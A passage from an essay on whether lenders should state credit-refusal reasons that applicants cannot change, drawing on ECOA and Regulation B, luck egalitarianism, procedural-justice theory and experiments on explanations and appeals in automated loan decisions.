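| Trait fixed from birth | National origin | Nothing |
| Fact fixed by the past | A bankruptcy | Nothing, though it will count for less in time |
| Fact that changes only with time | Length of residence | Wait |
| Circumstance set by others | A weak local economy | Move away, or try another lender |
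| Error in the record | A stranger's debt in her credit report | Dispute it |

Applicants can't change their past conduct, even when they were responsible for it. Owen may have paid late because he forgot, but he still can't go back and pay on time. *Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) uses criminal records to show that a person may be unable to change something she chose. Being unable to change something is therefore a different complaint from never having chosen it, and Owen is entitled only to the first. The late payment won't stay on his credit report permanently, because the FCRA generally stops bureaus from reporting late payments after seven years and bankruptcies after ten.

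Facts that change only with time are further outside an applicant's control than they seem. Ruth could reduce her time at her current address to zero tomorrow by moving, but she can only wait for it to grow. She had more control in the past, when she could have turned down the job in Dayton. Waiting also helps only if the period being measured has begun. Someone with no credit accounts does not acquire a credit history by getting older, because a lender has to approve her first.

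An applicant can't control circumstances set by others, such as a factory closure that makes every job in town less secure, or a fall in the value of the house she offers as collateral. She could leave town, but her length of residence would then restart at zero. The lender also sets the cut-off, and Ruth had no say in it.

Errors in a credit report are an odd case, because the applicant did not cause them but can usually have them corrected. Corrections take time, though, so an error may be as far outside her control as her date of birth if she needs the money this week.

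### Control, protection and relevance

Whether an applicant can control a factor, whether a lender may use it, and whether it has any bearing on repayment are three separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs. People can easily confuse them and assume that if an applicant can't control a factor, the lender may not use it or it has no bearing on whether she will repay.

| Factor | Can the applicant change it soon? | Does ECOA protect it? | Does it help predict repayment? |
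|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | No | Yes | No |
| Youth | No | Partly | Yes |
| Height | No | No | No |
| Length of credit history | No | No | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marital status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the applicant's car | Yes | No | No |
| Card utilisation | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column is partly guesswork, because the answer depends on what else the lender knows. Marital status might help predict repayment, because a second earner can cover a missed wage, but it might add nothing once the lender knows the household's income. Skin colour may well correlate with default in raw data, since it correlates with wealth, but the "No" in the table applies to two applicants with the same finances. The first column also uses a loose standard of control. People can convert or marry within weeks, but either is a lot to ask of someone who wants a loan.

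ECOA's list of protected characteristics is hard to explain by control alone. Applicants can't control their race or national origin, but the list also covers the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights, which is a choice. Presumably Congress protected it because people would otherwise be afraid to dispute a bill. Applicants may spend years waiting for officials to decide their immigration status, yet the CFPB lets lenders consider it. In its comments, the CFPB adds that refusing someone for not being a citizen is not in itself discrimination by national origin. It explains that a person's immigration status and ties to the community, such as continued residence in the area, could affect the lender's ability to get its money back.

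The best-known statement of the idea that control should matter is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), decided the year before Congress passed ECOA. A man in the armed forces could automatically claim his wife as a dependant, but Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, had to prove that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support. Eight justices ruled for her, and four of them described sex, like race and national origin, as an "immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth". They wrote that burdening people for such a trait seemed to violate the principle that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility.

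The four justices did not rely on that principle alone, because intelligence and physical disability are also accidents of birth and they had to explain why sex was different. They argued from relevance, saying that sex frequently has no relation to a person's ability to perform or contribute. Clarke cites the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who pointed out that once relevance decides which unchosen traits a government may use, "there's not much left of the immutability theory".

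Religion raises a different problem because people do change it. The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino, whom Clarke also discusses, points out that Jews can generally convert or hide their religion while Black people generally can't change or hide their race, but that this hardly makes anti-Semitic laws more legitimate than racist ones. Many courts have responded by redefining an immutable trait as one so central to a person's identity that nobody should have to give it up. This definition covers religion and could be stretched to cover marriage.

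Clarke objects that the new definition requires judges to decide which traits are important, and that it leaves out traits people are ashamed of. She writes about employment, but her objection also applies to credit. Few people regard a bankruptcy as central to who they are, and most who have one would rather not. A test based on identity therefore doesn't protect the applicants whose records harm them most.

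### Age as a lawful reason

Age is partly protected because Regulation B treats older and younger applicants differently. A lender may score age directly if its system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", on condition that it does not penalise applicants aged 62 or over. The Federal Reserve has a parallel version of the regulation, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which defines a penalty in two ways. One is a score lower than the lender's own experience with older borrowers justifies. The other is a score lower than that of the younger age group it favours most. If e is the number of points that experience justifies and m is the most that any younger group receives, then

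points for applicants aged 62 or over ≥ max(e, m).

Suppose a scorecard gives 5 points to applicants under 25, 15 to those from 25 to 39, and 25 to those from 40 to 61. The lender must then give applicants aged 62 or over at least 25 points, even if its data justify only 20. If the data justify 30, it must give them 30.

Ruth, at 23, has no such floor under her score. Her lender may give her 5 points for her age, which she has even less control over than her residence. She is protected by the requirements for the lender's scoring system. Under the eCFR text, the lender must build the system from data on creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, use accepted statistical methods, and revalidate the system periodically. Any system that doesn't qualify counts as "judgmental", the regulation's term for evaluation by a person's judgment, and a lender using one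 may not base a decision on age. So a lender may score Ruth lower for her youth only as long as it can show that its system predicts repayment. A state cannot protect her further by forbidding lenders to consider age in a sound scoring system, because the federal rule overrides such laws.

In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to help interpret other information about the applicant. The CFPB's comments note, for example, that a young applicant with a short employment record may have just entered the job market, and that an elderly applicant with a short time at an address may have retired and moved. An officer who reasoned this way might view Ruth's eleven months of credit more favorably, since few 23-year-olds have much more.

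The lender must name every principal reason, even when one is age. Ruth could receive a letter that gives "Age" as a reason and, a few lines away, the required paragraph saying that federal law bans age discrimination. She might reasonably take this for an admission of guilt. The CFPB's comments on notices allow, but do not require, the lender to add that ECOA permits the use of age in certain scoring systems.

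Age can also affect the result without appearing in the letter. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not regard this as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide age range that includes the elderly. Ruth's age would decide which card applied to her, and the same answers might earn a different total on the other one. Because reasons can come only from scored factors, her letter would presumably list items from the under-30 card and leave out her age. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July, left these rules in place, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

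The ban on age discrimination in *15 USC 1691* applies only to applicants with the capacity to contract, which minors generally lack. A lender can therefore usually refuse a seventeen-year-old because of her age. The lender must disclose this automatic refusal to her, but it need not reflect any doubt about whether she would repay. The lender may refuse because a court might not enforce the contract if she didn't. Unlike Ruth, who doesn't know how many months of residence would be enough, the seventeen-year-old knows when she will no longer be refused for her age.

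### A bankruptcy that followed an illness

Denise, another invented applicant, ran a bakery until an illness kept her off work for most of 2022. She filed for bankruptcy the following year. She has since recovered and held a steady job for more than two years, but a lender refuses her application and gives "Bankruptcy" as the reason.

She can't change the fact that she went bankrupt, and it is hard to say whether she chose it. She signed the petition herself, and perhaps she decided at some point not to insure against loss of income, but she did not decide to fall ill. The word "Bankruptcy" does not distinguish her from someone who lost the bakery by gambling.

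Under Regulation B, a lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks, any information suggesting that the history does not accurately reflect her creditworthiness. Denise's medical records and two years of payslips seem to be the kind of information the CFPB meant. They count because they bear on whether she will repay now, not because her bankruptcy wasn't her fault. A former gambler with evidence that he had stopped could make the same kind of request.

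The rule requires the lender only to consider the information, and the lender may still refuse her. She also has to ask the lender to consider it, but an adverse action notice does not have to tell her that she can.

### Is it unfair to judge people on what they did not choose?

Many people will feel that Denise has a better claim to the loan than the gambler, even if both are now equally likely to repay. Political philosophers known as luck egalitarians take this feeling seriously. They hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. G. A. Cohen, whom Miller quotes, described the aim as eliminating "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect the sufferer's choices. Arneson (1999) describes the ideal luck-egalitarian society as one in which inequalities in people's prospects come only from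 voluntary choice or faulty conduct.

Applied to credit, the argument is that people who can't borrow are often worse off, because they lose the purchase or pay more for it elsewhere. Ruth has a short credit history largely because she is young, and she did not choose when to be born. So refusing her credit adds to a disadvantage she did nothing to deserve.

Her short residence is harder to classify, because she chose to move. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, describes Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the result of a risk that a person should have anticipated and might have declined, such as buying shares. Brute luck is everything else, such as being hit by a meteorite. Most luck egalitarians would compensate people only for bad brute luck. Ruth took the job in Dayton freely, but it would be strange to say she should have anticipated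 losing 35 points on a scorecard she had never seen. On Dworkin's definition, her short residence therefore looks more like brute luck than her free choice suggests. If lenders published their scorecards, it would look more like option luck.

Denise's illness is brute luck too, but Dworkin notes that insurance links brute luck to option luck, because buying or declining it is a calculated gamble. Part of her loss becomes option luck if she turned down cover she could have afforded, but not if no insurer would have covered her at a price she could pay.

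The usual reply is that lenders are trying to predict who will repay, and a factor can help them do so whether or not the applicant chose it. A lender that refuses Ruth is not punishing her for being 23, just as an insurer that charges more for a house beside a dry forest is not blaming the owner. If the lender ignored short credit histories, more of its loans would go bad, and other borrowers would probably pay for them through higher rates. Some of the people it approved would also be worse off, since a default would damage their credit records for years.

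This reply seems right about blame, and it also explains why a factor can be a bad one even if the applicant chose it, such as the colour of her car. But American credit law does not treat predictive value as enough to justify every factor. A lender may not score older applicants lower than its most favoured younger group, even if its data support doing so. Under the CFPB's rules, it also may not use statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children and therefore lose income, and it must assess part-time or pension income on the applicant's actual circumstances. In each case Congress or the regulators decided that some accurate predictions about groups did not justify the harm to people in those groups. They could have decided the same about length of residence but didn't, and the prediction argument alone cannot show that they were right.

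Prediction can also help cause the disadvantage it measures. Lenders refuse Ruth because her credit history is short, and each refusal delays her opening an account that would lengthen it. Clarke argues that discrimination law should depend less on whether victims chose a trait and more on how biases combine to exclude people from opportunities. She is again writing about employment, but her argument seems to apply at least as well to credit, since a short credit history partly reflects other lenders' decisions.

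The best-known critic of luck egalitarianism is the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who gave the theory its name. Knight reports that she objects to it because it abandons people who suffer badly from their own imprudence, and because applying it means prying into people's lives to decide how responsible they are. A lender that tried to follow it would have to ask why Denise fell ill, whether she could have bought insurance, and why Ruth moved. Arneson answers that luck egalitarians who care about people's welfare can count intrusion as a harm and avoid policies that do more harm than good. That probably rules out questioning every applicant, but Denise could still benefit from the theory only by proving to strangers that she was a victim, which Clarke considers disempowering.

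Anderson also worries about people who earn little because they look after children or sick relatives, since the theory seems to imply that their poverty is a choice. According to Knight, several defenders reply that a sexist division of labour gives these people worse options from the start, so their low incomes are largely bad brute luck. The reply is plausible, but a lender would find it difficult to separate bad luck from choice in this way, because it sees a gap in someone's employment but doesn't know what options she had.

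Lenders may not be the right institutions to do this sorting. Luck egalitarianism is a theory about how a society should distribute advantages, and it doesn't require each private lender to correct for bad luck in each application. A government could guarantee part of the first loan to anyone with a short credit history and spread the cost of defaults across all taxpayers. That would meet much of the luck-egalitarian objection to Ruth's refusal without requiring her lender to treat eleven months of borrowing history as being as informative as eleven years.

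## Procedural justice and the case for stating reasons a person cannot change

Procedural justice concerns how someone reaches a decision, so Ruth's lender could have been right to refuse her and still have treated her unfairly. The lender sent her a letter naming two true facts about her that she cannot change. Whether the letter made the decision fairer depends on what a fair procedure requires, and the main theories differ on that.

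### Control, rules and respect

Modern research on procedural justice began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who analysed procedures by who controls them. Lea and Walker (1979), in *Efficient Procedure*, divide control into two kinds. Decision control is the degree to which a participant can settle the outcome alone. Process control is control over how the parties define the dispute and develop information about it. Two people who bargain with each other keep both kinds, but they have neither if an autocrat investigates and decides as he pleases. Parties in an American court fall in between, because a judge or jury makes the decision but the parties choose much of the evidence and argument.

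Ruth's application was close to the autocratic extreme. She could have turned down an offer, but only the lender could approve the loan. The lender chose the questions on the form, and nobody asked her what she thought five months in Dayton showed. The lender wasn't even neutral, since it was deciding about its own money. The letter came too late to give her any control over that decision, although it may give her a little over the next one.

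According to *Organizational Justice*, a survey of research on fairness at work, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal took a different approach in 1980 and listed six rules that any fair procedure for allocating resources should follow. For each rule, Ruth's letter might either satisfy it or let her see whether the lender did.

| Rule | What it requires | What Ruth's letter gives her |
|---|---|---|
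| Consistency | The same standards for everyone, over time | Nothing, since she sees only her own result |
| Absence of bias | A decision-maker who sets aside prejudice and self-interest | A statement that discrimination is illegal, but little that would help her detect it |
| Accuracy | Correct information | A chance to check the facts, but not the prediction |
| Correctability | A way to reverse mistakes | A way to dispute errors in her credit report, but no appeal against the refusal |
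| Representation | Attention to the concerns of the people affected | Nothing |
| Ethicality | Methods that meet ordinary moral standards | An honest statement of two factors, which she can judge for herself |

The scoring system may do better than the letter on consistency. A scorecard gives every applicant with five months at an address the same 10 points, which different loan officers probably wouldn't. Ruth's lender may follow the consistency rule perfectly, but Ruth would have to see other applicants' files to know. The letter helps most with accuracy and correctability, and mainly when something in the file is wrong.

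Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies how people judge courts and the police, gives a shorter list in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* (2008). People want a chance to tell their side before the decision (voice), a decision-maker who applies rules consistently and openly (neutrality), courtesy and regard for their rights (respect), and signs that the decision-maker sincerely considered their case (trust). Tyler used data on people's experiences in court to estimate how much each of these influenced their overall view of the procedure. Voice had the largest total influence (0.55), followed by neutrality (0.49), trust (0.30) and respect (0.28). Voice influenced that view indirectly, by affecting how neutral, respectful and trustworthy people thought the authority was.

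Ruth's letter does best on neutrality, because it names part of the rule the lender applied. It also shows her some respect by telling her what to do and where to go, which Tyler counts as respectful treatment. It gives her no voice. An automated letter can hardly show sincere consideration either, and it would be slightly dishonest for the lender to try to make it do so.

### Fair procedures and procedures that feel fair

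Tyler's figures show what people think of a procedure, not whether it is fair. The term "procedural justice" covers both, but MacCoun (2005) writes in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that researchers now use it mostly for studies of how people react to the procedures they are subject to.

An applicant can feel fairly treated when she has not been, or unfairly treated when she has. Suppose Ruth's lender had sent her a warm letter, signed by a named manager, that thanked her for her patience and gave a false reason. She might have thought well of the lender. A curt letter with the true reasons would have treated her more fairly, though it would perhaps have felt worse.

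*The Relationship Between Justice and Status in Dispute Resolution*, a blog post, describes research in which people who had a chance to speak saw the procedure as fair even after being told that their views could not affect the outcome. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* finds that public views of courts' legitimacy depend more on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned than on how fairly they seem to decide. MacCoun concludes that people who value voice and dignity as signs of their standing are open to manipulation.

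Applicants' feelings still matter. A procedure that leaves people feeling insulted harms them, and people sometimes feel that a procedure is unfair because it is. But if the only case for stating reasons were that applicants feel better afterwards, the same case would justify telling them a convincing lie.

### The argument and its premises

A better argument for stating reasons does not depend on how applicants feel:

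1. A refusal of credit affects an important interest.
2. When a decision affects an important interest, fair treatment requires that the person can check whether the standard applied to her was accurate, relevant and lawful.
3. She can check this only if she knows the reasons that actually decided her case, whether or not she can change them.
4. So the lender must tell her those reasons, including any that she cannot change.

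The argument never mentions improvement, so it applies to Ruth's five months in Dayton as readily as to an unpaid bill.

Most people would agree that credit is important when it pays for a home or for the car someone drives to work. A store card matters less. Being refused credit can affect Ruth's important interests even if she had no right to the lender's money, just as being turned down for a job can affect an applicant's. She could apply elsewhere, but the next lender may buy the same score from the same bureau.

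A harder question is how much this interest justifies requiring of the lender. The philosopher Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), points out that a good case for giving people explanations establishes a right to them only if it is strong enough to justify the burden of providing them. For Ruth's scorecard, the lender has to do some subtraction and send a letter. A lender with a complex model has a heavier burden, because it may have to buy and test explanation tools or switch to a simpler model.

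### Private lenders and due process

The idea that people must be able to check decisions about them resembles due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. The guarantee does not bind private lenders, and Selbst and Barocas leave it out of their analysis because it concerns the government's use of algorithms.

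Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale take the opposite view in *The Scored Society* (2014). They argue that the due process tradition should shape the rules for private scoring too, so that people can challenge scores that misjudge them and regulators can test the scoring systems.

The best support for their view is that some reasons for due process apply no matter who decides. Ruth's lender collected facts about her and applied a standing rule that she had no part in making. A friend who declined to lend her $6,000 would have done neither, and wouldn't owe her a written explanation. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), adds that the public has a role in setting the goals of many private decision systems, including those for credit. If so, lenders are accountable to the public as well as to their shareholders.

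The analogy is limited because Ruth can try another lender, while a welfare recipient has no other government to apply to. Her claim to a full hearing is therefore weaker than his. But a short list of reasons costs far less than a hearing, so a weaker claim may be enough to justify requiring the list.

Even if a lender must answer to someone, that person may not be Ruth. Strandburg quotes Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who think institutions should justify their models to regulators with real powers rather than to individuals. A regulator can examine the model and thousands of applications, while Ruth has one letter. Gillis and Simons seem largely right about who should judge whether the lender's rule is relevant and lawful. But no regulator knows when Ruth moved to Dayton, so she would probably be the only person to notice if the lender had the wrong date. The second premise is therefore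 slightly too strong. It should require only that the applicant can check the facts and that someone competent can check the rule.

### How much a bare reason lets her check

A reason that an applicant cannot change can still alert her to an error, such as a wrongly entered moving date. Without knowing the lender's reasons, she could in principle check everything it held about her, and her free credit report lets her check part of it. But the report won't include what the lender took from her application form, and she would not know which entries had affected the decision.

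Taylor offers a philosophical account of explanation that does not depend on control. On a widely held view, one way to explain an event is to name a factor without which it would not have happened, whether or not anyone could have changed that factor. A thrown rock explains a broken window in this sense. Several years at her address would have got Ruth the loan, so her five months there explain the refusal. Owen's reasons meet this test less well, since none of them accounts for his refusal by itself.

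It is much harder to check whether a reason is relevant, because a rule that Ruth can follow may still be nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense. They describe a medical model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did survive more often, but only because they monitored their breathing, reached hospital earlier and got more intensive treatment. Once the rule was visible, anyone who knew a little about asthma could see something was wrong.

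Selbst and Barocas think cases like this are unusually easy. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even an expert might not know whether to reject the pattern or learn from it. "Length of residence" seems closer to the skin cancer case.

A reason's relevance is even harder to judge when the points for it fall and then rise, as they have on real scorecards. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor described one from around 1980 that gave 39 points to applicants who had been at their address for less than six months. Applicants got 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for up to about three and a half years. They didn't get 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. On that scorecard, Ruth would have earned more points for her five months than for three years.

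Selbst and Barocas call notices like Ruth's outcome-based explanations, because they give the facts that mattered in one case and not the rules of the system. Even the full rules would not show whether those rules were justified. To judge that, they argue, people need to know how the lender developed the model, including the options it considered and rejected. None of the official sample letters gives this information. An applicant can also learn very little from her own notice about whether a rule is lawful, since she cannot see how it affects other people.

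### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, attack the idea that an applicant can learn what actually decided her case. Many explanation tools leave a complex model unchanged and construct an account of its decision afterwards. Babic and Cohen object that these accounts are not unique, since others may fit equally well, and call them insincere because they may not describe what produced the decision. An applicant cannot safely plan around such an account or use it to judge whether she would be right to resent the refusal. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, such as simple additive ones or short decision trees, and accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

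This is a serious problem for lenders that use complex models, but a less serious one for the argument. If a lender owes applicants the true reasons and cannot get them from its model, the lender has grounds to use a different model. The CFPB reached much the same conclusion about the legal duty in a 2022 circular, which it has since withdrawn.

The contrast that Babic and Cohen draw is also a little too sharp. Owen's scorecard is about as interpretable as a model can be, and his lender could still lawfully send him either of two lists of reasons, because it had to reduce a calculation to a few phrases. But with an interpretable model, the lender could show Owen the whole table, and the choice of which four reasons to print would hardly matter.

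### A reason without a hearing

Even an accurate letter may not amount to procedural justice, because Ruth never gets to answer it. Lea and Walker list notice, along with a hearing and cross-examination, among the features that give the parties more process control. Notice sent after the lender has decided gives her little of that control.

People also seem to want hearings for their own sake. MacCoun describes a New Jersey programme that tried to save time by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to informal arbitration. Cases took longer than before because many people who would otherwise have settled privately wanted the hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. The motive litigants cited most was telling their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning.

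The best reply is that reasons have to come first, because a hearing would be almost useless if Ruth didn't know what case she had to answer. Even without a hearing, reasons at least let her correct a mistake or choose another lender. On this view, the letter is part of a fair procedure, but the lender can't claim that sending it is enough.

It is also hard to say what Ruth would do with a hearing, since both facts in her letter are correct. She could explain that she moved for a steady job, which may well bear on whether she will repay. But this would help only if the person listening could override the score. Otherwise, the hearing might improve her opinion of the lender but could not get her the loan.

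### Explanations that placate

Selbst and Barocas worry that explanations can have the same effect. They discuss interactive tools, like those Citron and Pasquale proposed and Credit Karma offers, that let a consumer try out changes to her record and see how her score would move. They warn that if the model is complicated, such a tool "could do more to placate than elucidate". The consumer will probably settle on a simple rule that fits the few changes she tried but is wrong about the rest.

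Businesses have a motive to placate people. MacCoun reports a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. Whether they sued was more closely related to how they felt their employer had treated them at the end than to how much they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per termination by making sure workers saw their treatment as honest and respectful. A lender could likewise see its adverse action notices as a way to placate rejected applicants and save money.

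One defence of notices is that a specific reason is easier to check than a kind word. A notice that cites "bankruptcy" will not soothe an applicant who has never been bankrupt. A fair process also doesn't make people accept every outcome. In another study that MacCoun describes, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair no matter how fair the trial had been.

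This defence is weakest in cases like Ruth's. The reasons she was given are true, but she cannot test how much they mattered, and she may conclude from a tidy list that the lender weighed her application carefully. Giving her the points and the cut-off would reduce the risk of misleading her, whereas withholding the reasons would leave her with only the kind words.

### When a true list hurts

An applicant who reads that a lender refused her because of her age, or because of a bankruptcy that followed an illness, may feel judged for what she is. If she can't change the reason, the letter also gives her no prospect of doing better. A fair procedure might make this worse. *Towards a Fairer Conception of Process Fairness* argues that under some conditions a very fair process keeps people from satisfying their need to feel good about themselves. One likely explanation is that a person can't blame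 a careful procedure for a bad result, as she could a careless one, and so has only herself to blame.

But withholding the reasons is not obviously kinder. Without them, Ruth might suppose that the lender thought she was a bad payer or disliked her surname, so reading "length of residence" could be a relief. A lender that hid its reasons to spare her feelings would also be deciding for her what she could bear. Regulation B allows lenders to give reasons only on request, which is a compromise, but some people will never ask, including some whose files contain errors.

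Better wording might do more good. "Limited credit experience" sounds like a description of Ruth, while "Our scoring system gives fewer points to people who have borrowed for less than two years" would describe the lender's rule and give her more information.

### Why lenders should explain at all

People who agree that lenders should give reasons often disagree about why, and some of their arguments fit Ruth's case better than others. Selbst and Barocas find three rationales in the literature: explanation is good in itself, it helps people act, and it makes it possible to evaluate the basis of a decision.

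The view that explanation is good in itself rests mostly on dignity. Selbst and Barocas mention Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a faceless bureaucracy makes grave decisions without input from the people affected, and they connect this fear with Tyler's work on procedural justice. Dignity easily justifies giving Ruth reasons she cannot change, because the justification doesn't depend on what she can do with them. But it gives little guidance on what kind of explanation she should get, such as whether two words on a form would be enough or whether even a two-hour interview would fall short. Dignity also does not automatically outweigh other values such as accuracy.

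The rationale of helping people to act seems to exclude Ruth if the only action that counts is raising her score. Selbst and Barocas also object that this rationale takes the lender's rules as given and makes the applicant responsible for finding a way around them.

Taylor understands action more broadly. In her example, an insurer denies a patient health insurance because of an existing medical condition. The patient cannot change the condition, but knowing the reason lets them look for different insurance or vote for changes to the healthcare system. Ruth could likewise look for a lender that ignores addresses, and she would know not to waste effort improving a payment record that is already perfect.

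The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whose framing of the right to explanation Taylor adopts, goes further in this direction. She bases the right on informed self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to represent and pursue their own interests within the institutions that have power over them. This includes holding an institution to account as well as planning around its decisions, so Ruth can use reasons even when she can't act on them in her next application. This view probably fits her case best. It also requires a fuller explanation than she received, because she can hardly argue against a rule when she knows only the name of one factor in it.

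Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge, whom Babic and Cohen cite, base a right to explanation on trust. If trust just means that applicants feel confident in the lender, a false but reassuring explanation could produce it too. The argument is stronger if an explanation must give applicants the evidence they need to decide whether the lender deserves their trust, but then the right rests mainly on their ability to check.

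Lenders would face the greatest demands if their decisions were open to evaluation, because they would have to defend the rule itself. On this rationale, Ruth's letter matters even if she gains nothing from it. If thousands of people learn that lenders turned them down because they had recently moved, voters can ask whether they want a credit system that penalises moving for work.

Taylor doubts that opaque systems can provide the explanations such an evaluation would need, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. An audit of outcomes could show how many newcomers a residence rule excludes and which groups they belong to. It would probably miss the one applicant who had lived in Dayton for six years but whose lender had the wrong date.

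## What experiments show about explanations and perceived fairness

Theories of procedural justice suggest that people will value an explanation, an appeal or both. Researchers have tested this on automated loan decisions, usually by describing a refusal, varying what the lender tells the applicant, and asking people how fair it seems. The answers give some idea of how a reader would react to a letter like Ruth's, but they don't show whether the refusal was fair. In one experiment, the explanation that drew the least criticism also concealed sex discrimination.

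### Advice that people can act on

Some recent studies test counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have led to a different decision. Ruth did not receive this kind of explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants who could interact with a counterfactual explanation reported much more trust, and felt they understood more, than those who read a fixed explanation, though some found the interactive one harder work. The sample was of moderate size, and participants reported their own trust, so higher trust might also come from users whom the tool had merely placated, as Selbst and Barocas feared.

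*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested when 41 participants would abandon a suggestion they had preferred. Participants had definite limits for changes to income and credit score, which they justified by what was feasible. They cared much less about presentation, choosing suggestions with round numbers only about half the time.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a study by Tominaga and colleagues (2025) in which people were much more likely to accept an automated decision if the accompanying recommendation seemed reasonable. How easily they could follow the recommendation mattered mainly when they doubted that they could follow it at all. The paper also reports that people tend to find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important factors, but that a counterfactual that doesn't suit their needs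 may be worse than a list.

Ruth would learn from an accurate counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan if she had lived in Dayton several years longer. If these findings carry over to her case, she might like that explanation even less than the words "Length of residence" alone.

### How much to tell

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, measured how perceived fairness changes as a lender reveals more. The 397 usable responses came from people recruited online, whose average age was 25.7 and nearly half of whom were students. Participants read about home loan applicants rejected by a model that the researchers had built from public data on 480 applications.

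Each participant received one of four levels of information, and each level included everything in the one before. Participants then rated the system from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness and on "informational fairness", meaning whether it gave adequate information about the decision.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Had enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
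| The factors used, with the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Also the factors' order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

The last column slightly overstates satisfaction because it counts people who skipped the question as satisfied. From the first row to the last, informational fairness rose by about one point, roughly a standard deviation, and trustworthiness rose by half a point.

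Listing the factors made no statistically significant difference to either rating. It mostly prompted people to ask how the lender had used the factors, and some wanted to know whether a given factor had helped or hurt. Regulation B lets lenders leave that question unanswered. Ruth's letter probably falls between the second and third rows, since it names the factors that counted most but doesn't say how they counted.

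Trust rose less than informational fairness because the extra information also gave people things to dislike, such as the model's use of gender and marital status. Schoeffer and colleagues estimated that, in standardised units, more information raised trust by 0.29 by making people feel better informed and lowered it by 0.09 in other ways, for a total effect of 0.20. The 0.29 is the effect of more information on informational fairness (0.37) multiplied by the link from informational fairness to trust (0.78).

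The step to the fourth row is hard to interpret because it added both more text and changes an applicant could make. The researchers used only factors that a panel of 20 colleagues had considered changeable, such as income and the size of the loan. The experiment did not test whether participants would have been just as pleased with an equally full account of factors that nobody could change.

The style of an explanation seems to matter less than the amount, at least to someone who sees only one style. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles:

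- a list of factors with the influence of each
- the change in each factor that would have altered the result
- the story of a similar past customer
- statistics about people in the same demographic groups

In one experiment, 325 people in the United Kingdom judged imaginary decisions about loans, insurance and other matters. Each participant saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Style had little effect on most ratings, although in the loan cases it had a barely significant effect on whether the process seemed fair (p = 0.046).

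Another 65 people saw all four styles, each from a different lender or insurer that had turned down the same person. For this group, style clearly affected how fair the loan process seemed (p < 0.001), and the process seemed less fair when the explanation described a similar customer than when it stated what would have to change. Ruth has only one letter, but after three more refusals she would be closer to this second group and might start to notice which lenders explained themselves badly.

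### An explanation compared with an appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated the effects of an explanation and a chance to contest. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan a bank had refused. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence decisions, and whether Kim could appeal. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants gave ratings from −3 to 3.

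Explanations made the refusal seem much fairer in the informational sense, accounting for 22% of the variation in ratings that the other conditions left unexplained. An appeal accounted for 14% of the equivalent variation in ratings of procedural fairness, which covered matters such as consistency, bias and the correction of mistakes. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to procedural fairness overall. In an exploratory analysis, participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

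Yurrita and colleagues used both kinds of rating to predict how fair people found the decision overall. Each extra point in the procedural fairness rating went with an extra 0.87 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. These are correlations, so they don't prove that an appeal would do more than an explanation to make a refusal seem fair. But they suggest that a lender like Ruth's, which gives reasons but no appeal, is neglecting what people care about more.

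The bank offered Kim one of two appeals. One let Kim object and send new information to the original decision-maker, and the other let Kim ask a different person to decide afresh. Both raised perceived procedural fairness by about the same amount, mostly because participants thought mistakes would be easier to correct. They still didn't think Kim had much of a voice. The average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. Some participants wanted Kim to be able to talk the decision over with a person, which neither appeal guaranteed.

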